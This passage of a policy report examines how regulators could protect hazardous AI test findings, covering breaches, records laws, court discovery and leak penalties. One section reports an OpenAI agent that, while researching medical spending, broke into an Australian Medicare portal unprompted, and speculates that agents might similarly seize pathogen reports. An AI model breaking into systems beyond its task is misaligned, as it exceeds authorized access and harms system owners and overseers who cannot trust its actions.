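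In the European case, intruders stole documents from a regulator that held companies' technical data. The European Medicines Agency disclosed in December 2020 that they had accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for their COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech said the incident did not involve a breach of either company's systems. In January some of the documents appeared online, and the agency found that somebody had altered correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. A thief could do the same with a biological finding, for example by editing a report so that a developer seemed to have hidden a danger. The agency holding the report would then have to either let the forgery stand or publish the true version.

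Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fixed the flaw soon after they found it but did not understand what they had lost. Companies could send test filings to the SEC's EDGAR system before an official announcement, and some contained real results. The SEC later sued a group of hackers and traders, alleging that they had traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made more than $4 million. Investigators could trace those trades, but a weapons program that stole finding C might leave no comparable trail.

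BioWatch is an American program that samples the air in more than 30 cities for signs of a biological attack. Baumgaertner (2019) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *It was sensitive data from a U.S. anti-terror program* that the Department of Homeland Security kept some BioWatch data on a contractor's website, outside the government's defenses, for over a decade. The site held the locations of some samplers, test results, a list of agents the program could detect, and response plans, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Sensitive data from DHS bioterror defense program was easily accessible online*.

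*The Government’s Bioterror-Response Website May Be Leaking Sensitive Data* (Government Executive, 2018) reports that Harry Jackson, the program's information security manager, warned his superiors in 2016. The department shut the site only in May 2019, after moving the data behind a federal firewall. *DHS Stored Bioterrorism Data On Unsecured Servers* (Handelman, 2019) quotes the newspaper's report that officials did not know whether hackers had ever got in. A security department therefore left information it considered very sensitive exposed for three years after an internal warning. The weakness lay with a contractor, and AI regulators are likely to rely on contractors too.

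### The NSA's stolen tools

Classified storage has also failed, and the damage was greater than in any of the five confidential cases. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted samples of NSA hacking tools and offered to sell more. It published a larger set in April 2017. The following month, attackers used one of the tools in a malicious program called WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide, including many in British hospitals.

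The government has never publicly established how the group got the tools. Investigators considered whether a hacker had stolen them, an insider had leaked them, or NSA staff had exposed them by mistake after using them on outside machines. The most recent files in the first release dated from 2013, so the NSA may have lost them up to three years before they appeared online. Security researchers later found that another hacking group, probably Chinese, had used some of the same tools in 2016, before the April 2017 release. That group may have captured them by watching an NSA operation.

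A hacking tool is harder to protect than a document, because its owner has to use it on other people's computers. Finding C could stay in a safe, so the case probably overstates the danger to a classified biological file. It is a better guide to finding B, a safeguard bypass that still works on a public model. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the April publication, but it protected only those who installed it, and many hospitals and companies hadn't. Finding B is easier to contain in that respect, because an AI developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers for all its users at once.

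Other losses of classified material, such as the CIA's Vault 7 files, were also discovered when somebody published the material. Separate networks aren't a complete barrier either. In 2008 malware spread through classified US military networks with no direct internet connection, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it.

### What a count of known breaches leaves out

Five known failures of confidential systems and one or two of classified ones do not show that classification is several times safer because, as with insider leaks, people can count only the breaches that somebody detected and disclosed. The share that becomes public probably differs a great deal between the regimes. CISA had to notify the plants because the possible exposure counted as a major incident under federal law. The NSA had no similar duty to tell the public, and an agency can classify the fact that it has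 lost something.

Suppose the public eventually learns of 80% of break-ins at confidential systems and 10% of those at classified ones. If four break-ins at confidential systems and one at a classified system were known, we would estimate totals of about five and ten. Classified systems would then have more estimated break-ins despite having fewer known ones. These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

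A fair comparison would also account for the number of systems in each regime, how long each had operated, and how hard attackers had tried to get in. Foreign intelligence services presumably try much harder to break into an NSA server than one at a state emergency office. If a developer began filing pathogen designs with the state office, those services might take more interest in it, and its past security record would be a poor guide to its future risk.

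An agency's statement that it found no evidence of theft needs similar care. At CISA, investigators examined the device and knew roughly when the intruder had been active, and the data was encrypted, so their finding is fairly strong evidence that no one took readable data. BioWatch officials didn't know whether hackers had got in at all, so the lack of evidence does little to show whether anyone took the data.

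The cases still show how systems fail. In several, the intruders got in through an internet connection, or the weakness arose from one, which classified networks don't have. The lack of that connection is a better reason to prefer classified networks for finding C than any count of breaches.

### AI agents and portals on the internet

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and opened non-public files. Its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to break in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first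 tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then moved to the Medicare portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to OpenAI's statement in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The portal was an old system that the government regarded as non-sensitive, and the minister responsible asked officials to move its data to a better-protected platform. The incident does not show that the same agent could have broken into a well-defended store of pathogen data.

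More worryingly, Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but waited until 10 September to email an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next day, 84 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these did not themselves create a new duty to report such incidents.

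A portal for biological findings could attract an agent in the same way. If a developer gave an agent a hard question about a virus, and a government server held a report with the answer, the agent might try to get the report to finish its task. If it succeeded, the developer would have a hazardous document in its logs without knowing where it came from. This is speculative, but the Medicare agent did much the same when asked about health spending.

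Deliberate attackers can use AI as well, and they benefit most from flaws that agencies are slow to fix. In October 2026, security companies and government agencies warned about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers at Calif, a small company, had found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and the security company Wiz reported them independently (Adam and Volz, *What is PHP?*, 2026). The flaws could let an attacker control a server without a password. Some governments took websites offline while they installed the fix, which disrupted services in the United Kingdom, Finland and Japan (The Korea Times, *What to know about the AI-detected security bug*, 2026).

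The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said that people had known about the flaws since at least 2024 but that work on a fix had stalled. The flaws had seemed too awkward to fix, then suddenly became urgent. The secret leaked before the fix was ready, when a post on a hacker forum mentioned details of the flaws, and the foundation released the fix a day early. Adam and Volz describe signs of an earlier leak from the group of researchers preparing it. Developers and agencies that share finding B would form a similar group, so they should have the fix almost ready before they add more members.

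Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity in the Obama White House, told AFP that attackers now need hours or days, rather than months, to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). He thinks companies no longer have time to test a fix at length before installing it, as they used to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to tolerate brief outages of internet services so that staff can make repairs faster. An office with a statutory portal might hesitate to follow this advice because developers have legal deadlines for their reports, but it could keep a phone line and a courier address for days when the portal is down.

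The same tools help defenders. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, and the analysis firm Dataminr had seen no confirmed break-ins by the day after the fix came out. Daniel said that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws and that he saw no sign of a rise. He expects software to become safer once developers check it with AI before releasing it. In the meantime, a filing portal's safety depends largely on its staff. A national agency with a security team on duty at night may keep up, but a small state office that installs fixes once a month would be exposed for weeks after each new flaw.

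These changes favor classified networks, since an attacker with a better tool for breaking into websites still can't reach them from the internet. A state office can get some of the same benefit by using its portal only to receive a short notice and collecting the hazardous pages by hand. The portal alone is probably good enough for finding A, the news that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

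## Handling records requests, court orders and transfers between agencies

A finding on a well-defended server can still be disclosed lawfully. A journalist can request it under a freedom-of-information law, a judge can order its holder to produce it, and an agency can forward it to another agency with weaker rules. Classification has a procedure for each of these cases, while the protection of a confidential filing depends much more on who holds the copy.

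### Releasing classified information

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. A requester who is refused can sue, and the judge can read the document in private. However, judges usually accept an agency's reasonable explanation of the damage that release would cause. The agency must still release any unclassified part it can reasonably separate. If confirming that a record exists would reveal something classified, the agency can refuse to say whether it exists.

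Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify an unreleased record after somebody has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision and considers each document individually. An agency that had carelessly left finding C (new technical output about a pathogen) unclassified could correct the mistake this way. But the government would have to own or control the information, which is doubtful for the results of a developer's private test.

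Anyone can also ask an agency to review a particular classified document and declassify it if secrecy is no longer justified. This is called mandatory declassification review, and the agency has a year to decide. Historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an exception applies, such as the one for weapons of mass destruction. That exception would keep Finding C classified only if a reviewer recognized what the finding was.

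Criminal trials are harder, because a defendant may need secret evidence to get a fair hearing. Suppose prosecutors charge an employee with selling finding C. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the defendant must tell the court before trial which classified information the defense expects to reveal. The judge decides in a closed hearing what the defense may use, and the government can offer a summary in place of the classified information. If the judge finds the summary unfair and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the information stays secret, but the judge can dismiss the charges. In civil suits, the government can assert the state secrets privilege, which a private company can't invoke for itself.

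### Federal requests for confidential filings

FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous unclassified information. The Supreme Court made this clear in 2011, after Glen Milner asked the Navy for maps and data on explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The Navy had relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, but the Court held that the exemption didn't apply. The justices accepted that the Navy had a strong safety interest, but pointed to classification, other exemptions or new legislation as the ways to protect it.

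Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act applies when another federal statute requires secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act qualifies, and so does a 2002 law that protects registration records of laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. Congress has not passed a comparable statute for AI biological findings. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not qualify because it is a state law.

That leaves exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a company or other outside person. Many courts used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp payments to individual stores. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its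 owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required, so a developer should get one in writing before submitting anything to CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models.

The decision helps a developer that submits finding B, a working safeguard bypass, because security tests of a product are plausibly commercial. It is less certain to help with finding C. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that information doesn't become commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A developer could argue that the transcript records a product test, but a requester could answer that a virus protocol nobody plans to sell isn't commercial information.

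Exemption 4 also fits poorly when CAISI's own staff produce the finding, because the government did not obtain it from an outside person. Only the parts that reveal something the company supplied would have a good claim to protection. The government can classify its own test results, so CAISI should decide whether to do so as soon as a test produces something like finding C, before a records request arrives.

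### Requests in California and the European Union

SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act is simpler because Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports, doesn't have to show that a report is commercial. The state constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access. According to the text in AGORA, their reason was that these reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

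Exemptions from the Public Records Act generally allow an agency to refuse a request without forbidding it to release the record. The need-to-know rule for internal-use summaries should prevent Cal OES from releasing the summaries voluntarily, but whether incident reports stay secret depends more on the office's judgment.

In the European Union, a 2001 regulation lets citizens and residents request documents from the European Commission. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, however useful the document might be to the public. This exception suits finding C better than anything FOIA offers for unclassified information. A company's commercial interests get weaker protection, because the Commission must release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

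If someone requested a developer's filing, the Commission would have to read the EU's regulation on public access to documents together with the AI Act's duty of confidentiality. To refuse the request, it would also need to explain why harm from disclosure was reasonably foreseeable. In 2020 the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release clinical reports over companies' objections, because the companies had not shown specific harm. A developer should therefore mark the hazardous passages and explain the danger when it files, while its biologists are available to help.

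### Where one SB 53 report can go

Suppose an attacker uses finding B to get expert help with a toxin and seriously injures 60 people. The developer reports the incident to Cal OES. SB 53 requires only a short statement, but the developer attaches the prompts that defeated its safeguards.

Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials will share such reports with legislators and the Governor, possibly with redactions, but the statute makes sharing optional, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes it as discretionary.

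Before transmitting the report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They don't have to record their reasoning, redact anything, notify the developer or obtain a promise of confidentiality. An official who has carefully considered these risks could still lawfully email the full prompts to a legislative committee.

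| Recipient | Records law that applies | Does SB 53's exemption apply? | Handling rules SB 53 sets for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | California Public Records Act | Yes | None |
| State agency, such as the public health department | California Public Records Act | Yes | None |
| Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Not expressly, though that law has its own exemptions | None |
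| Federal agency | FOIA | No | None, though federal rules for sensitive data may apply |

A transfer to a federal agency changes the report's protection the most, because the report becomes a federal record that the agency can withhold only under a FOIA exemption. The FBI could probably use the exemption for law-enforcement records whose release might endanger someone's life. A research agency would have to rely on exemption 4, or on classification if it could establish control over the information.

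A developer might also file directly with a federal agency. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then comply with those instead. A report filed this way would never have the state exemption.

Classified documents keep their restrictions when they move between agencies, and the originating agency can mark a document so that recipients may not pass it on without permission. Cal OES could impose similar restrictions by agreement. California's records law already lets an agency share an exempt record with another government body without waiving the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential and limits access to people authorized in writing by the head of that body. Cal OES could require those terms before every transfer, including transfers to the Legislature.

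Cal OES could send different versions of a report to different recipients. Legislators need to know that an attack happened and whether the company followed the law, but they don't need the prompts. Governor Newsom's expert group on AI policy advised giving advance notice of specific vulnerabilities to people who can fix them. Opponents of SB 53 quoted that passage to the committee. SB 53 includes no such step for Cal OES, so the agency could forward details of a bypass before the company has fixed it.

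The transfer clause covers reports from employees as well as incident reports. A developer can't use a secrecy agreement to stop an employee responsible for safety incidents from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The transfer clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, where finding C is more likely to appear. On a cautious reading, Cal OES is not allowed to forward them. That limits the number of copies but might also make officials hesitate to warn a federal biodefense agency.

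From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or national security. If only one developer has an incident that year, the public may be able to identify it, but would not learn how the failure happened.

### Court orders for unclassified findings

An exemption from records requests does not stop a court from ordering disclosure. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery and can subpoena outsiders. The people injured in the toxin attack could subpoena Cal OES for the report or demand the original from the developer. No clause in SB 53 protects either copy from discovery. Cal OES could claim California's privilege for official information received in confidence, but a judge would usually weigh secrecy against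 the plaintiffs' need for the evidence.

Demands for records can be very large. In a copyright case in 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. A similar order for safety-testing records could cover hazardous transcripts that nobody had thought to separate.

A judge can limit the danger with a protective order that restricts who reads the documents and how they store them. The readers might still include a dozen lawyers and several expert witnesses on each side, none of whom the government has vetted. For finding C, the developer should ask the judge to let one biologist whom both sides accept examine the file at a secure location and answer the parties' questions. Any sealed filing should stay off the federal courts' electronic system, because sealed files have been stolen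 from it.

A 2002 law gives stronger protection to information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security. FOIA doesn't apply to these submissions, state records laws can't force their release if the department shares them with a state, and nobody may use them in a civil suit without the company's consent. A plaintiff can still seek the company's original records. Most biological findings would fall outside this law, but legislators could copy its rules so that a filing kept more of its protection when it was shared.

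### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 the US government tried to share hazardous biological findings only with people who needed them, without classifying the findings. Two federally funded teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes between humans, but 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections had died by February 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his team's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's to *Science*.

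The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board wanted the journals to remove the methods and mutations but publish the conclusions, so that health officials would know the virus could become more contagious. On 30 November 2011, it asked *Science* to do this, and it put the request in writing the next day, according to the journal's statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September.

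The request was not binding, and the journals agreed to consider it only if flu researchers and health officials had some way to get the full details, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). Board member Michael Imperiale said the government had led the board to believe there would be a way, as reported in WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). In December, officials promised to try to build a secure system for legitimate scientists and health officials around the world.

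Redacting the data created a need for a restricted channel to share it, but export law was a major obstacle. American export controls exempt fundamental research because scientists publish it openly. Once the government withheld details for security reasons, that exemption would no longer apply, and sending those details abroad could require a license. Even showing them to a foreign colleague inside the United States could count as an export. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* concluded that these laws would have made it impossible to share the redacted data.

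Foreign governments also had reasons to object to American control of the results. An international agreement links countries' sharing of flu virus samples to the benefits of research on them, and some countries might have stopped sending samples in response. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended full publication. They also concluded that nobody could devise a restricted channel quickly, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

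The Congressional Research Service lists basic administrative questions that were also unanswered: who would store the details, how officials would judge present and future applicants, and what penalty would stop a recipient from passing the information on. The classification system has rules for these matters, but its clearance requirements would have excluded most of the foreign scientists the board wanted to reach.

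When the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, it asked about the channel, but officials were still looking for one. Members read revised papers, heard from the scientists and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority argued that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak for the data to help much soon. Both groups asked for a controlled way to share sensitive results. The board also advised leaving out additional information that could help someone build a highly lethal, airborne virus.

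How much the missing channel affected the vote is disputed. According to CTV News, one member said afterward that the board would have preferred redaction but had decided it wasn't feasible. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* similarly describes an all-or-nothing choice. In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, who dissented, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal. The missing channel probably made some members more willing to accept publication, but it can't fully explain the vote because the papers and the evidence had also changed.

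The health department had judged the restricted channel infeasible for the two papers. It accepted the new advice, and both papers appeared in 2012. *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in the future, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for doing so.

A developer that files finding C with one agency avoids some of these difficulties, but they return if the agency needs help from a vaccine laboratory abroad. Because a company's private test usually isn't fundamental research, sharing its details with a foreign scientist may require an export license from the start. The agency should therefore choose likely recipients and arrange licenses before it receives a finding. The criteria in the board's November report can help it decide which findings need this treatment. They include whether research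 produced a more dangerous virus, whether harm could come soon, whether countermeasures are weak, and whether someone could misuse the results with little extra information and accessible skills.

### Harmful official releases

Officials can also declassify information that they should have kept secret. The US Army ran a biological weapons program from 1943 to 1969, and officials later declassified many of its reports, which a government information service sold to the public. In January 2002, a few months after anthrax letters killed five people, *The New York Times* reported that anyone could still buy reports on making biological weapons.

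The administration began withdrawing more than 6,600 technical documents, most of them about producing biological or chemical weapons. It could stop new sales but could not recover every copy that libraries and private buyers already had. Executive Order 13526 now allows an agency to reclassify information after an authorized public release only if the agency head approves it in writing and the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. A protocol that thousands of people had downloaded would almost certainly not meet the recovery condition.

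In March 2006, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence began posting documents online that American forces had captured in Iraq. Members of Congress had pressed for their release, partly because they hoped the public would find evidence of weapons programs. That spring, United Nations arms-control officials secured the removal of a document that contained information on nerve agents. The office later posted about a dozen documents on Iraq's nuclear research before 1991. Weapons experts considered parts of them a basic guide to building an atomic bomb. Officials shut the site in November, after the *New York Times* asked about the experts' complaints.

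In both cases the people who authorized the release did not recognize the danger or gave it too little weight. Even if reviewers had caught 99% of 6,600 hazardous reports, 66 would have gone out. A 1998 law led to checks for nuclear Restricted Data before old files become public, but biology has no comparable law. An agency that holds finding C should therefore label it, whether or not it is classified, as requiring a biologist's review before any release. At Cal OES, the person relying on that label might be a records clerk who normally has 10 days to decide whether to grant a request.

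## Punishing unauthorized disclosure

A records clerk who follows office procedure and mistakenly releases finding C (new technical output about a pathogen) has probably committed no crime. An employee who secretly emails it to a friend may have committed one, but the penalty depends heavily on where the employee got it. In the United States, the same disclosure could bring up to ten years in prison if the finding came from a classified file, and up to one year if it came from a company's filing at a federal agency. If it came from the developer's own server, the employee might only lose a job.

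### The penalties

No American law punishes every leak of classified information. Congress passed such a bill in 2000, but President Clinton vetoed it. Prosecutors choose among narrower laws, mostly in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The table gives the maximum penalty per offense and omits most fines.

| Law | Who can commit the offense | Information | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
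| 18 U.S.C. 793 | Anyone | National defense information | Willful, or gross negligence by a person entrusted with it | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794 | Anyone who passes it to a foreign government | National defense information | Intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Anyone | Classified information on codes and communications intelligence | Knowing and willful | 10 years |
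| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Federal staff, contractors and consultants | Classified documents they remove | Knowing, with intent to keep them in an unauthorized place | 5 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone | Restricted Data (nuclear weapons information) | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe disclosure will | Life with intent, 10 years with reason to believe |
| 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Federal staff and a few others | Companies' trade secrets, processes and operations | Knowledge that it is confidential | 1 year and loss of the job |
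| Defense Production Act | Anyone | Confidential information the government collected under the act | Willful | 1 year, a $10,000 fine, or both |
| California Government Code 1222 | Public officers and employees | Information they have a legal duty to protect | Willful | 6 months |
| EU Staff Regulations | Current and former EU officials | Unpublished information from their work | Intent or negligence | Dismissal, sometimes with a reduced pension |
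| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Government staff, contractors and some later recipients | Defense, intelligence, crime and other listed subjects | Knowledge or reasonable cause to believe | 2 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Anyone | How to make or use a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | 20 years |

Several of these laws would rarely apply to biology. Section 798 might apply if the National Security Agency intercepted a foreign laboratory's messages about an AI model and somebody leaked the intercept. Section 1924 covers an official who takes a classified pathogen file home, even if nobody else reads it. If the official gives the file to someone else, the main law is section 793.

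An agency can also discipline its own staff without a trial. Executive Order 13526 requires sanctions for anyone who knowingly, willfully or negligently discloses classified information to an unauthorized person. The sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access.

### What section 793 protects

Section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, dates from 1917, decades before presidents created the modern classification system. It protects information "relating to the national defense" and does not mention classification. A prosecutor has to prove that a document relates to the national defense even if it is stamped Top Secret, and could in principle bring a case over an unstamped document.

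To convict someone of handing over a document, prosecutors must show that the person acted willfully. If the person passed on information in another form, such as by word of mouth, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. A biologist who memorized a protocol and recited it to a friend would therefore have a somewhat better defense than one who gave the friend a photograph of it.

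The section also punishes some carelessness. A person entrusted with national defense information commits an offense if, through gross negligence, they lose it or let someone remove it from its proper place. So does a person who knows that somebody has stolen it and fails to report the theft promptly to a superior. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison. A leaker who deliberately helps a foreign government faces up to life in prison under section 794.

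### Whether a biological filing could qualify

Suppose a developer submits finding C to CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. Nobody classifies it, and a CAISI employee then sends it to a stranger. Courts have developed three tests that determine whether section 793 applies.

The first is a connection to national defense. In 1941 the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase broadly to include "related activities of national preparedness" as well as the armed forces. A method for making a pathogen could meet this test, especially if military scientists were using it to plan vaccines. Courts also ask whether disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy, which would be easy to show for finding C.

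The remaining test, that the government held the information closely, is much harder to meet. The developer still has a copy, dozens of its employees may have access, and the company may be free to publish it. A defendant could reasonably argue that the information isn't a government secret. The prosecution would have a better case if CAISI had kept a short list of readers, marked the file, and had the developer promise secrecy in writing.

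The section also punishes disclosure only when the recipient is "not entitled to receive" the information. For a classified document, clearance and need-to-know rules determine who is entitled. No comparable rules exist for a voluntary submission to CAISI, so the defendant could argue that the law gave no fair warning of what it prohibited.

Finding A, that a model has crossed a capability threshold, would probably fail the first test. Finding B, a working safeguard bypass, might pass it if the armed forces used the model, but would otherwise look like a flaw in a commercial product. A report held only by Cal OES, California's emergency services office, is an even weaker candidate because the federal government doesn't hold it.

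Prosecutors have other options for unclassified records. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) mentions Jonathan Randel, who leaked sensitive but unclassified information from the Drug Enforcement Administration to a London newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under a law against stealing government property rather than the Espionage Act, which includes section 793, and he received a year in prison. The theft law could cover an agency's copy of finding C, although courts disagree about whether information alone counts as property. Section 793 may give a filing extra protection, but a developer should not depend on it.

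### Laws written for confidential information

Section 1905 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, is the main criminal law protecting a company's filing at a federal agency. It covers information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work that a federal employee learns on the job. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the employee must also have known the information was confidential.

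Finding B fits this law fairly well, since a bypass reveals how a company's product works. Finding C fits if the protocol counts as one of the company's processes, but a defendant could argue that the company makes chatbots and has never made a virus. Another appeals court has held that section 1905 covers at least everything in exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. A developer that explains in its filing why a finding is commercially sensitive therefore strengthens both protections.

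Most contractors fall outside section 1905. It covers private-sector employees on one formal exchange program with the government, but not an outside biologist CAISI hires to check a transcript. Charles Littlejohn was also a contractor, and prosecutors could obtain his five-year sentence only because a separate tax law covers contractors and makes disclosing tax returns a felony. Congress has passed no such law for AI filings.

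The Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies for national defense, has a broader rule. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that required reports on the largest AI models, including the results of biological red-teaming, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, nobody may disclose information collected this way if the President considers it confidential or the company has asked for confidential treatment. The President can lift the restriction if secrecy would be against the interest of national defense.

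This rule applies to "any person," so it could cover the contractor whom section 1905 doesn't cover. But it protects only information the government obtained under that part of the act. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer can't assume that information submitted under one is protected. If a future president revived mandatory reporting, the filings would be protected automatically, although the maximum sentence would still be only one year in prison.

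SB 53, California's frontier AI law, creates no offense for a Cal OES employee who leaks a report. A general state law makes it a misdemeanor for a public employee to willfully neglect a legal duty. Prosecutors could apply that law to a leak of an internal-use report, because SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict those reports to people who need them. They would find it harder to apply to a leak of an incident report, which Cal OES has no clear duty to withhold. Another California law punishes public employees who sell confidential information, but it was aimed at insider dealing and seems to cover only information that could affect somebody's investments or real estate. It probably would not cover the sale of a protocol to a foreign weapons program, which would have no such financial interest in it. The most likely consequence for an employee who leaks a report is dismissal.

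European Union officials must not disclose unpublished information they receive in their work, and the duty continues after they leave. The AI Office's staff therefore have a broader duty of secrecy than California's staff do, and even negligence can lead to disciplinary action. The EU's staff rules do not provide for imprisonment. A member state's prosecutors could bring charges under national law, but only if the European Commission first lifted the official's immunity for official acts. Outside contractors such as SecureBio aren't officials, so their penalties come from their contracts and national law.

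### Damage in the British law

The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many disclosures criminal only if they cause damage or are likely to. For example, a civil servant who leaks defense information commits an offense if the leak endangers British forces or makes them less capable. Members of the intelligence services, however, commit an offense by disclosing anything about their intelligence work, even if the disclosure does no harm.

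Most staff at the UK AI Security Institute are ordinary civil servants, and a pathogen protocol from one of its tests may not count as defense information. The act's provision on crime probably fits better, because it covers information whose disclosure would be likely to result in a criminal offense, such as making a biological weapon. Finding C could meet that description without any classification marking, but Finding A probably couldn't, because a score gives a criminal very little help.

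The act also applies to a journalist who publishes protected information received from a government leaker, if the journalist had reasonable cause to believe that the law protected it. This goes further than American practice, but the maximum sentence is two years. The National Security Act 2023 allows a life sentence for someone who obtains or discloses protected information for a foreign power.

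### People the laws miss

The largest gap in the law concerns the developer's employees. Their copy of finding C usually isn't a government secret, so section 793 probably doesn't apply, and section 1905 doesn't cover them. Federal trade secret law allows up to ten years in prison for an employee who steals the finding to benefit somebody economically, knowing that this will harm the company. An employee who posts it online without payment may not meet those conditions. The company can dismiss or sue the employee, but neither would retrieve the protocol.

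A new offense for leaking hazardous findings would also need an exception for whistleblower reports to the authorities, such as the employee reports SB 53 protects. Otherwise, it could punish the people regulators most need to hear from.

Later recipients of a report may have fewer duties than the agency that sent it. If Cal OES forwards a report to a legislative committee, an aide who leaks it breaks no rule in SB 53. A federal scientist who receives the same report is subject to section 1905, but a university colleague the scientist consults is not. Someone who breaches a written secrecy agreement usually faces a lawsuit, but Pozen notes that such suits work poorly against leakers, who give no warning and rarely make money.

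Section 793 is broad enough to cover journalists, but the First Amendment gives them a strong defense. Pozen wrote in 2013 that the government had not prosecuted a member of the media for possessing or publishing leaked information in the previous half century. It later charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. People still disagree about whether he was acting as a journalist. The First Amendment defense would be weaker for publishing a working virus protocol than for publishing a test result, as it would be in a challenge to a court order against publication.

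Prosecutors can easily charge someone who breaks into a server from abroad, because American hacking and economic espionage laws apply whether or not the files are classified. Arrests are harder, since Russia and China don't hand over their intelligence officers for trial. Penalties do very little to protect a filing from those services, which makes secure storage more important.

### Spreading weapons information with criminal intent

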